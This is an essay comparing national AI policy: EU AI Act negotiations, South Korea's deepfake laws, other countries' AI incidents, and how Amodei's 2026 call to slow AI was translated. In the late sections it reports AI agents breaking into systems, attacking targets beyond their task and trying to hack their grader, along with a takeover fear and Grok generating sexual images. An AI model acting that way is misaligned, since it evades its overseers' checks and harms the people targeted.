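In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep the second idea of risk out of the law by opposing stricter controls for the most powerful models. Negotiators had already agreed on these controls, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. The three governments pressed Spain, which was then chairing the member states' negotiations, to change course, and Brussels Signal (2023) reports that European Parliament officials walked out.

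Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argues that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself". On that view, a law on uses is enough. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models, as general-purpose models were usually called at the time. Developers would have to publish a model card, a short document with facts such as the model's size, intended use, limits and test results. A governance body could check the cards. It could not impose sanctions at first, but the EU might introduce them later if companies kept breaking their codes of conduct without correcting the problem.

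This works for a biased hiring tool, because the harm depends on where people use it. It works badly for a model that can find security holes by itself, because every product built on the model gets the same ability and a small company downstream can't do much about it.

Reporters interpreted the two-page paper very differently. Agence Europe called it a U-turn that made a compromise less likely. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), a Reuters story, said it would probably speed up the negotiations. Perhaps because of the word "mandatory", DailyAI said the three countries wanted something stricter than the Act.

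The final deal, on 9 December 2023, went against the three on the main point but kept parts of what they wanted.

| Demand in the paper | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Codes of conduct in place of legal duties | Legal duties, which companies can meet by following a code of practice |
| Model cards | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| No separate tier for powerful models | A separate tier above 10²⁵ operations |
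| No sanctions at first | No fines for the first year, then up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The threshold also helped European companies for a while. In late 2023 hardly any model exceeded it, and probably no European one did. But outside estimates put Mistral Large 2, which the French company Mistral released in July 2024, at about twice the threshold.

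### France and the fear of falling behind

France had a company to protect, Mistral, which three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in Paris in the spring of 2023. Cédric O, a former digital minister, was an adviser and shareholder. Two days before the date on the three-country paper, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in a public post that the Act should remain a law about product safety and regulate uses rather than models. The paper's position closely resembles his, but the three governments had already taken it in the negotiations before he posted. After the deal, President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented.

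French organisations of authors and musicians urged the government to accept the Act, because its rules for general-purpose models include copyright duties. France was among the last to drop its objections before all 27 governments approved the text on 2 February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed those who had defended the French company as Europe's independent alternative to American companies.

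The main French policy document of the time is the Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Our AI* (2024). The prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, had set up the commission to "help make France a country at the forefront of the AI revolution", according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*. Mensch and O were both members. *Our AI* has a section on the "worrying weakness" of France and Europe, and its 25 proposals include public investment of €5 billion a year for five years. The commission didn't ignore the dangers, since it also wanted a world organisation to evaluate AI systems, but it mostly framed the problem as France and Europe being behind others, and the remedy as more investment.

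French governments thought this way before Mistral existed. According to the national audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), the state focused on strengthening AI research from 2018 to 2022, then turned to spreading AI through the economy. Mistral may have sharpened French demands in Brussels, but it can't have created the aim behind them.

French official writing generally discourages fear of AI. In late 2024, the rapporteurs Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin presented a report on AI to parliament's science office. They said that people should understand the technology instead of fearing it, and quoted Marie Curie in support (Assemblée nationale). Their report makes 18 recommendations, five of them for the summit that France was about to host.

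That summit began as a sequel to Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023. The French think tank Institut Montaigne still described it that way in January 2024, and used the occasion to call for a national authority to test the performance and risks of the newest models (*L'urgence d'un espace de compétences et de recours sur l'IA*, 2024). By the time governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, it had become the AI Action Summit. Safety came under "trust in AI", one of five themes alongside public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, and global governance. Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment. His envoy for the summit, Anne Bouverot, had co-chaired the 2024 commission, which probably explains why the two resemble each other.

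About 60 countries, including China, Japan and South Korea, signed the summit's final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The British government thought the statement was too vague on governance and too weak on national security.

The French defend the change by arguing that nearly all countries outside the rich world care about jobs and access to computing power, but few are interested in a meeting about extinction. A few days before the summit, France also founded its institute for evaluating AI, though without giving it legal powers over companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

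The summit passed no law, but on its second day the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim damages. The date may be a coincidence, because the withdrawal was part of the Commission's annual work programme, but the summit and the withdrawal fit the same change of mood.

### Germany's factories and works councils

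Germany also had a foundation-model company, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, and its digital minister, Volker Wissing, defended the three-country paper with an argument much like France's. "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology", he told Reuters, if Europe wanted to compete at the top level (DailyAI). Researchers wrote to the government that month to warn against leaving foundation models out. Less than a year later, Aleph Alpha moved away from competing on large models.

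The longer-lasting German complaint comes from manufacturers. The government's 2018 strategy promoted "AI made in Germany", and much of that AI goes into machines, cars and medical equipment, which already have safety rules. Manufacturers therefore talk less about losing an AI race than about having to prove the same thing under two sets of rules. In July 2025 the heads of Siemens and SAP called for a fundamental revision of Europe's rules on AI and data in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. The coalition that took office that year had already promised to apply the Act with little bureaucracy. Removing machinery from the Act's main regime addresses this complaint more directly than any French or Spanish one.

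German debate also has a strong tradition of data protection. In a 1983 case about a census, the Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution. In 2023 the same court struck down rules in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police analyse large amounts of data automatically, because the conditions for doing so were too loose. In this frame, the danger is that an authority or company learns too much about a person, and the remedy is a legal limit on what it may do with the data.

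In 2024 Germany's data protection authorities offered to be the main supervisors under the AI Act, but the government preferred the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telephone and energy networks and deals more with industry.

Germany is also unusual in its works councils, which employees elect. Since 1972, an employer has needed the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. A 2021 law gave councils the right to an outside expert when they assess AI, and specified that their say over criteria for hiring and transfers also applies when AI draws up those criteria. But in January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there.

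The postponement of the high-risk rules affects employees more in countries where works councils are weaker than in Germany. The EU Act will require employers to inform workers before using high-risk AI on them, but only from December 2027. A German works council can already negotiate over a program that ranks employees, while employees in those countries are waiting for the EU rule.

### Italy and the Pope

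Italy was the first EU country to pass a comprehensive national AI law alongside the Act. Law 132 took effect on 10 October 2025. Anyone who harms a person by spreading deceptive AI-altered images, video or voices of them without their consent faces one to five years in prison. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI. Doctors and judges keep the final decision. Professionals must tell their clients when they use AI, and employers must tell their staff. The law allows up to €1 billion of investment in technology companies.

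Italy's AI law states that it adds no duties for AI systems and models beyond those set by the EU. That leaves Italy room to regulate people, such as those who spread deepfakes, more than the companies that make the tools. Opposition politicians objected that the two supervisory agencies, for digital administration and cybersecurity, answer to the government.

The law's key word is *antropocentrico*, "human-centred", which may reflect the Vatican's influence. In February 2020 the Vatican's Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM and the Italian government signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti advised Pope Francis on AI and also chaired an Italian government committee on AI and the news media. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni invited Francis to the G7 summit in Apulia in June 2024, where he warned against taking decisions about people's lives away from people.

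The dates allow for only some of this influence. Meloni's cabinet approved the bill in April 2024, two months before Francis spoke at the G7. The Rome Call came early enough to influence the bill, but the European Commission was already using "human-centric" in 2019, and the word remains in the Act's first article, so an Italian official could have taken it from Brussels instead. Francis's most concrete request at the G7 was a ban on weapons that choose to kill by themselves, and Law 132 does not cover defence. The Pope's statements probably did more to make the government's language persuasive to Italians than to make its law stricter.

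His successor, Leo XIV, said in May 2025 that he chose his name partly because AI was bringing another industrial revolution, which posed challenges for human dignity and labour. Italian publishers describe the threat to labour more narrowly. That October their federation complained to the communications regulator that Google's AI summaries were a "traffic killer" for newspapers. The dispute is about who gets paid, as is the one between Japanese newspapers and Perplexity.

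### Spain wants to supervise

Spain didn't join the three-country paper and could hardly have done so, because it was chairing the negotiations and wanted a deal by the end of the year. It had also started preparing to apply the Act before it was adopted. In August 2023 the government approved the statute of AESIA, an AI supervision agency in A Coruña and the first of its kind in the EU. A decree that November set up a sandbox where companies could try out the Act's future rules for high-risk systems.

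Spain's cabinet approved a draft law on the good use and governance of AI in March 2025. It would divide supervision between AESIA and existing bodies, including the data protection agency, the central bank for credit scoring and the electoral board for elections. It would make failure to label AI-generated content a serious offence and let authorities provisionally withdraw a system from the Spanish market after a serious incident, such as a death. The digital minister, Óscar López, said when presenting the draft that AI could improve people's lives or spread lies and attack democracy.

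Much of the bill sets penalties and names authorities, as the EU Act requires of every country, so it is weak evidence of a distinctly Spanish fear. Spain's earlier choices are better evidence of its concerns. After years of conflict over delivery riders, a 2021 law required companies to tell workers' representatives about the algorithms that affect pay, hiring and dismissal. Civio, an investigative journalism foundation, also spent years asking the state for the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for cheaper electricity. It complained that citizens couldn't check a decision about their own bills, and it won in the Supreme Court in September 2025. BOSCO is ordinary software that applies fixed rules, so the AI Act may not cover it.

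Spain also has industrial aims. Its 2024 AI strategy funds ALIA, a family of public language models for Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. But Spain has no company like Mistral, and a government without a frontier developer gives up less when it supports strict rules for frontier models. This difference in industrial interests explains the sides governments took in November 2023 better than language does, since the three allies, France, Germany and Italy, speak different languages, and Spanish is closer to Italian than German is.

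### Did industry weaken the Act?

The order of events is the first evidence that calls for a delay influenced the Commission. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report had made competitiveness the EU's main theme, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November. According to Euronews (2025), software for analysing CVs, marking exams and assessing loans would have until December 2027 to comply. The companies had asked for two years and got 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 for products.

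The delay could also let some systems avoid the high-risk rules indefinitely. The rules apply to a system already on sale before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could keep selling it to private employers without ever meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

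Defenders of the postponement reply that nobody could have kept the original date. Companies were supposed to rely on harmonised standards, technical documents that turn a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" into something an engineer can test. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, two months after the high-risk rules were originally due to begin. According to the Omnibus's recitals, member states were also late in setting up their authorities. A company can legally comply without a standard, but it risks guessing wrong, and a small company can bear that risk less easily than a large one like Siemens.

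This reply is convincing about the dates, but it explains much less about the weaker training duty or the special treatment of machinery, since the late standards made neither necessary. Companies also supply many of the experts who write the standards, so industry is partly responsible for the delay it benefited from. Pressure also came from outside European industry, since Vance had attacked the EU's digital rules in his Paris speech.

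The industry explanation also has to account for what companies failed to get. The Omnibus kept the duties for the most powerful models, which France, Germany and Italy had tried to prevent, and left their dates unchanged. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August. Mistral itself signed the code of practice in 2025. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act overregulated and the changes "more cosmetic than real", and thinks Brussels has only gained time. By October the other standards for high-risk AI were still in development.

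## Do local incidents lead to new AI laws?

In 2024, South Korea's National Assembly took one month to criminalize watching sexual deepfakes. Its members had been introducing bills for a general AI law since 2020, and they passed one three months after the deepfake law. Perhaps scandals with visible local victims lead to narrow changes in criminal or privacy law, while general AI laws have other causes. Most of the best-known incidents fit this pattern, though the EU's response to the chatbot Grok only partly fits.

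### Iruda and the privacy commission

In December 2020 the Korean company Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot that talked like a 20-year-old student. It had more than 750,000 users within a month. Some complained that it made abusive remarks about gay people, disabled people and ethnic minorities. It then turned out that Scatter Lab had trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 users of its other apps, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses.

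The Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on 12 January 2021. On 28 April it imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for eight violations of the existing privacy law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Users had agreed that Scatter Lab could use their data for "new service development", but the commission decided they could not have expected this to mean a chatbot. The dispute began over hateful language but became a case about consent, probably because Korea had a law on consent and no rule on abusive chatbots.

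Civic groups argued that ethics should not depend on goodwill and demanded clear legal norms for AI, The Asia Business Daily reported that January. But the commission followed with a checklist that companies could use to assess themselves. Iruda also cannot have started the push for a general AI law, because the science ministry dates the first bill to July 2020. Users sued as well, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a June 2025 judgment that is under appeal.

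### From a list of schools to a prison sentence

Korea had a problem with sexual deepfakes long before 2024. In March 2020, during the scandal over the "Nth Room" (Telegram chat rooms that traded in the sexual exploitation of women and girls), the National Assembly made it a crime to fake a sexual image of someone in order to distribute it. Members also discussed punishing people who kept or viewed such images, but left this out of the law. Most of the known victims were entertainers, and the public took little notice. A 2023 count by the company Security Hero found that 53 percent of the people in deepfake pornography online were Korean.

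Baek and Park (2025), in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a study for Gyeonggi Province's women and family foundation, collected the official figures.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake sex crimes reported to police | 156 | 160 | 180 | 964 (to 25 October) |
| Suspects | 78 | 85 | 120 | 506 (to 25 October) |
| Takedown demands by the content regulator | 1,913 | 3,574 | 7,187 | 23,107 |

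Between 2021 and 2023, takedown demands nearly quadrupled, while reports to the police hardly rose. Victims had reasons not to report. Police suspended 38 percent of their deepfake investigations in 2023, and about 40 percent of the defendants sentenced since 2020 had received suspended sentences. Police reports jumped in 2024 partly because the crime became more common, but probably also because news coverage prompted people who would have kept quiet a year earlier to go to the police.

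In May 2024 Koreans learned that two graduates of Seoul National University had made about 2,000 sexual deepfakes, with 61 victims. No new law followed immediately, though a new National Assembly was only just taking office. The law changed after 25 August, when a list of schools whose pupils might be victims spread online. The education ministry had counted 196 victims in schools since January by 27 August, and 617 by 6 September, including 588 pupils and 27 teachers. Of the 506 suspects police had identified by late October, 411 were teenagers, including 78 who were too young for criminal punishment.

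Members of the Assembly introduced 54 bills between 27 August and 20 September. BizHanKook's *Flash in the pan when incidents hit, copy-paste content* found that most repeated bills that had lapsed with the previous Assembly. Members could reuse old drafts, which helps explain the speed. The judiciary committee approved the main bill on 25 September, according to The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment for possessing or viewing deepfake sex* (2024). The full Assembly passed it the next day by 241 votes to none, with eight abstentions, and the government promulgated it on 16 October.

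| Act | Old penalty | New penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual fake without consent | Up to 5 years in prison, if the maker meant to distribute it | Up to 7 years, whatever the purpose |
| Distributing it | Up to 5 years | Up to 7 years |
| Distributing it online for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
| Buying, keeping or watching it | None | Up to 3 years, or a fine of up to 30 million won |

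The new text closes a gap that had already appeared in court cases. Han Min-kyung, whose study Baek and Park summarise, read 124 judgments under the 2020 offence and found that convictions often depended on whether prosecutors could prove an intention to distribute.

The committee's version would have punished only people who "knowingly" kept or watched a deepfake, but the opposition had that word removed just before the vote. The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment* concluded that people can now go to prison without knowing what they were watching. This is probably too strong, because Korean criminal law normally requires intent even where an offence doesn't mention it.

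The frame that won was that the pictures were a sex crime, and that those who made and watched them were responsible and should go to prison. Pupils mostly saw it the same way. In an education ministry survey that November, 92 percent blamed whoever made the fake, 76 percent blamed weak punishment and 37 percent blamed online platforms. None of the answers that Baek and Park list mentions the companies whose apps make the pictures. The definition of the offence doesn't mention AI either, and it applies equally to somebody using Photoshop. It may not cover some likenesses made with newer AI, because it applies to altered recordings of a person, and Baek and Park warn that a model can produce a likeness without an original recording.

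On 14 November 2024 the Assembly also allowed undercover investigations of digital sex crimes against adults. The Star's *South Korea permits undercover investigations of digital sex crimes targeting adults* (2024) reports that 272 of the 273 members present voted in favour. In December the Assembly passed rules on confiscating the proceeds of these crimes. But the declaration of martial law on 3 December and the impeachment that followed drew public attention away from the subject. The police crackdown ended in March 2025, and Baek and Park complain that nobody even issued a press release about its results.

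### Where did the AI Basic Act's labels come from?

Exactly three months after the deepfake vote, the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which requires companies to label AI output. The drafts predate the scandal, so we can't conclude from the timing that the scandal led to this requirement.

*인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), a paper by four civic groups, compares eleven of the AI bills before the Assembly in October 2024. Six required companies to tell users about generative AI and label its output. The groups had published comments on one of the six, by Jeong Jeom-sik of the ruling party, on 1 July, eight weeks before the list of schools appeared. Another of the six, by Ahn Cheol-soo, has a lower bill number, so it must be older than Jeong's. Shin & Kim name the sponsors of all six among those whose bills went into the final Act.

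The separate rule that deepfakes need a label people can recognise seems to have been written with deepfakes of politicians in mind, or at least with reference to Korea's election law. Since the end of 2023, that law has banned deepfake campaigning in the 90 days before a vote. Its definition of a deepfake is nearly the same as the Act's, and both include the test of being hard to tell from reality. The sexual crimes act has a different definition, which covers material that someone has edited, combined or processed in a sexual way.

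The scandal may still have helped the Act pass. The government's plan against deepfake sex crimes, published on 6 November, included stronger management of AI risks, and the science committee approved the merged AI bill 20 days later. However, the ministry's announcement of the Act mentions international competition, the American executive order on AI and the EU's law, but not deepfakes. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* reports that the new Assembly mostly debated which ministry would enforce the law and how far regulation should go.

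South Korea's AI Act was a poor response to the deepfakes, if it was meant as one. Macao News' *Disagreements emerge over South Korea's 'world-first' AI law* (2026) discusses civic groups' criticism of the Act alongside the 2024 deepfake crisis.

### Five cases from other countries

Elsewhere, too, the first response was usually to apply a law that already existed.

| Incident | Scale | Frame that won | Legal result | Was there already a law or bill? |
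|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits, national scandal by 2020 | Tens of thousands of parents | Injustice by the state | Compensation, a public register of government algorithms, a unit to oversee algorithms | Privacy law, but no general law on algorithms |
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | The whole country lost access for about four weeks | Unlawful use of personal data | An order to OpenAI | Yes, EU privacy law |
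| Almendralejo, Spain, September 2023 | More than 20 schoolgirls | Sexual abuse of minors | A youth court put 15 boys on probation; the cabinet sent a bill to parliament in 2025 | Yes, the criminal code |
| Face-swap fraud in Baotou, China, April 2023 | 4.3 million yuan from one businessman | Fraud | Police recovered most of the money; no new law at once | Yes, rules on synthetic media |
| Home-made computer virus in Kawasaki, Japan, 2023 | One man, no known damage | Computer crime | A suspended prison sentence | Yes, the criminal code |

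The Dutch scandal is the hardest to fit into the pattern. For years the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters over small mistakes and demanded that they repay all their childcare benefits. A program that scored applications for risk gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The measures on algorithms go well beyond a criminal offence, though they mainly concern the state's own software. The scandal can't have led to the EU's high-risk rules, because the Commission had already outlined that approach in February 2020. It may have contributed to the duty of public bodies to assess how high-risk AI affects fundamental rights, which the European Parliament added in 2023. Some members cited the Dutch parents when they argued for it.

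On 20 March 2023, a ChatGPT bug let some people see the titles of other users' chats and parts of their payment details, affecting users in both Italy and Korea. The Italian privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It also objected to how the company had trained its models and to the lack of age checks. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy until late April. Korea's privacy commission fined the company 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for exposing the data of 687 Koreans (OECD, *OpenAI Fined for ChatGPT Data Breach Exposing South Korean Users' Personal Information*, 2023). Both authorities could act under existing privacy law. The results were very different, more because of the authorities' choices than because of the harm.

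The girls in the Almendralejo case were younger than many of the Korean victims, and the case was widely covered in Spain, but the cabinet took 18 months to send parliament a bill that would make sexual deepfakes a separate offence. The existing code had allowed convictions in the meantime, so the gap in the law was smaller. Spain also did not have many lapsed bills on the subject.

China's rules on synthetic media had been in effect for three months when a fraudster used a friend's face on a video call to get a man in Fuzhou to send money within ten minutes. Chinese police themselves publicised the fraud, which became famous as the Baotou case, mainly as a warning. The face-swapping app Zao had spread across the country in August 2019, and rules requiring labels on faked audio and video followed that November. But a draft of the civil code had already proposed in April 2019 to ban violating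 people's rights by faking their likeness. Where the state directs the news, an incident that gets a lot of attention may be one that officials had already decided to act on.

In Japan, a man without much technical training got chatbots to help him write a virus. Prosecutors could charge him under an offence that predated generative AI, so the case was, if anything, an argument against a new law. This suited the government's advisers, who wanted to rely on existing laws.

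### The same pictures in every country

Around the start of 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 of children. Victims lived in many countries. Because the tool and the harm were the same everywhere, it is easier to see what each country's laws and politics contributed to its response.

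Indonesia and Malaysia used existing powers to block Grok within days, and later restored access. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, and the government brought into force a law, passed by Parliament the year before, that made creating such images a crime. French prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X. Korea's communications regulator asked X how it would protect minors. Making the images was already a crime in Korea under the 2024 law, but the AI Basic Act required little more of the company than a watermark. Japan's government asked X for improvements, but the AI Promotion Act provided no penalty if X refused.

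The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the EU's AI Act did not ban tools for making sexual deepfakes. Parliament and the member states added a ban after the Grok affair, and it stayed in the final text of July 2026. Because the ban followed the incident and closely matches the harm, this is good evidence that an incident with visible victims can change a general AI law. Conditions were favourable, though, because the Act was already being amended to give companies more time, and adding a ban to a bill in progress is much quicker than proposing a new law. The ban is also about as narrow as a criminal offence.

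Korea and Japan were also revising their AI laws in 2026, but neither has used the revisions to ban such tools. Of the amendments introduced in Seoul that summer, none that the press described would ban them. Japan's November outline leaves sexual images to existing law. Korea arguably had less need for a ban after 2024, since it could already punish users. That explanation fits Japan less well, because it has no national offence aimed specifically at sexual deepfakes of adults.

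### Did the agent break-ins matter abroad?

When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, there are no humiliating pictures, and often nobody outside the two organisations involved knows about it. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal became a focusing event there once it was public. There is much less evidence from other countries.

One example in China's safety framework of 14 September probably comes from the July break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in didn't determine when the framework was published, because the committee responsible had also published in September in both previous years. The framework can't have been influenced by the Medicare case, which became public only later that month.

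Japan is the most plausible case of a foreign incident contributing to a binding law. Its working group first discussed penalties on 28 October, about a month after the Medicare news, and "unexpected behaviour" by AI is one of the three dangers in its outline. But the group also gave other reasons, such as foreign laws, and might well have written the same outline without the break-ins.

Korea's bill on AI agents predates the Medicare news, so the launch of Anthropic's Mythos 5 is more likely to have prompted it. Similarly, European governments were already discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, but agreed on a separate tier for the most powerful models only afterwards. Neither launch was an accident with victims. Rules on the most capable models may owe more to demonstrations of what a model can do than to any harm so far.

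### The incidents nobody remembers

Comparing famous incidents makes incidents look more influential than they are, because people remember cases such as Korea's deepfakes and the Dutch benefits scandal partly because they led to action. Databases reduce this bias only a little. The OECD monitor that recorded OpenAI's Korean fine, for example, relies on news reports, so it misses harms that no newspaper covered.

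A law can also follow a scandal by chance. If a country had a widely reported AI scandal every two months on average, at random, 78 percent of all laws would follow one within three months even if scandals had no influence on legislators. The Korean deepfake law meets a stricter test than timing, because 35 of the 54 bills named deepfakes as their reason and the final text fits the harm. The AI Basic Act followed the same scandal by four months but does not meet that test.

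A fairer method would start with incidents and then check whether new laws followed. Korean figures allow a rough version of this. Takedown demands for sexual deepfakes roughly doubled in 2022 and again in 2023, but the National Assembly left the same gap in the law open. In August 2024, the victims were different, or at least people had a different idea of who could become one. In the education ministry's survey, 86 percent of girls and 63 percent of boys said the school cases had made them anxious.

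The civic groups' paper of October 2024 mentions two other Korean incidents little known abroad. In December 2023 KB Kookmin Bank dismissed 240 call-centre workers after introducing an AI service. In November 2023 an industrial robot mistook a worker for a box and crushed the worker to death. The groups asked the Assembly to treat dangerous machinery as high-risk. The Act's list of ten sensitive areas includes drinking water and nursery schools but not industrial robots.

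## How did each language receive the September 2026 call to slow AI?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his call to slow AI in English on Saturday 12 September 2026, and it reached Korean, Japanese and Chinese readers within about a day. *Anthropic首席执行官撰文呼吁放缓前沿AI进展，马斯克赞同* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) described it on the Chinese portal Sina about an hour after publication. Reactions to this one text are easier to compare than reactions to AI scandals, which reach each country at different times and with different victims. If translation weakens warnings about AI, comparing this coverage with the original should show it.

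### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", for two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI had become much better at building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, he was alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which, by his account, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

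Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year were too weak to deceive people or attack anything, so studying them for such faults would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and he believes that researchers could greatly reduce the danger if they had an extra year or two. He did not ask companies to stop training models. His plan has three steps:

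1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with much the same access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Parts of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
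3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, with ways to verify that everyone complies.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the third step in more detail. Amodei thought the most feasible agreement was a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and hardest to agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. He compared this to Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

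Some of the essay's other clauses mattered a great deal in Beijing. It promises that pacing will not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". According to 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from a nationalist news site in Shanghai, Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while staying ahead of China. He also wanted tighter controls on advanced chips, model weights and distillation (training one model on another's output).

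### Who agreed and who objected

Elon Musk replied that Amodei was right. Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), which also quotes Altman as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

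Some critics objected more to who was proposing the plan than to the plan itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He agreed that the race was dangerous. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they thought their models were dangerous, and that giving up some performance for reliability was good business anyway. Embedded evaluators would partly address Karpf's objection because outsiders would do the checking, but a company that volunteers for inspection can later withdraw.

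Trump opposed any slowdown. On 13 September he said that the United States was ahead of China, that whoever wins AI wins, and that he wanted to stay in front.

Other people thought Amodei did not go far enough. Four days before the essay, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives, and his post had more than 160 million views by the time the essay appeared. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence and imprison offenders for up to 20 years. 龙 reports in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* that Amodei rejected a complete ban in a CBS interview on 13 September because it would also mean giving up medical breakthroughs. In the same interview he compared the evaluators to food inspectors. Asked whether inspectors could keep up with AI, he said that how fast they could keep up might help set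 the limit.

The first step has progressed furthest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Limits on speed were still only a proposal. Amodei included them among five principles for a future American law, along with risk assessments, testing and audits.

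### "Pace", "adjust", "brake" and "stop"

"To pace" is awkward to translate. It means to set a sensible speed, which in this essay is a lower one. In Chinese, 瓦砾村夫 wrote "slow the rhythm of the frontier", and 龙 wrote "hit the brakes for frontier AI". 北京日报's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), published on the Beijing city newspaper's app, used "control". RFI's Chinese service (2026), part of French public radio, translated "frontier" as *bianjiang*, the word for a border region, so in its version Amodei wanted to regulate the pace of "this borderland".

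Korean newspapers mostly used the phrase *sokdo jojeol*, "adjusting the speed", for the call. 전자신문's *[ET시론]AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026), an opinion column in Electronic Times, has it in the title. The phrase is literally milder than "slow", since adjusting a speed can also mean raising it, but Koreans usually understand it as slowing down. It is also a fair translation of "pace". Some articles used *gamsok*, which means deceleration.

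Two Chinese articles kept the essay's central sentence largely intact. 钛媒体's *科技巨头呼吁AI减速，马斯克、奥特曼等罕见赞同* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, strengthened it slightly to "we have no choice but to slow". 凤凰网's *一边狂奔一边喊停！AI大佬罕见达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal ifeng based on the New York Times, quoted it accurately.

But the same ifeng article later calls the essay an appeal for the industry to pause, which Amodei had explicitly said it was not. Korean writers made the same mistake. A reporter's column, AI포스트's *[기자수첩] AI 수장들의 자발적 ‘스톱’…안전 없는 무한 경쟁은 재앙이다* (2026), described a voluntary "stop". ZDNet Korea's *AI 개발 멈추자는데, 멈출 수 있을까* (2026) referred to a "temporary halt" to AI development. That column is signed AMEET and appears in a series called "The AI's Eye", so an AI apparently wrote it.

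Some inaccuracies made the proposal sound milder than it was, but several made it sound more drastic. This is evidence against the idea that translation softened the warning. The exaggeration may still have made the proposal easier to reject, because a halt is easier to dismiss as impossible than a slowdown.

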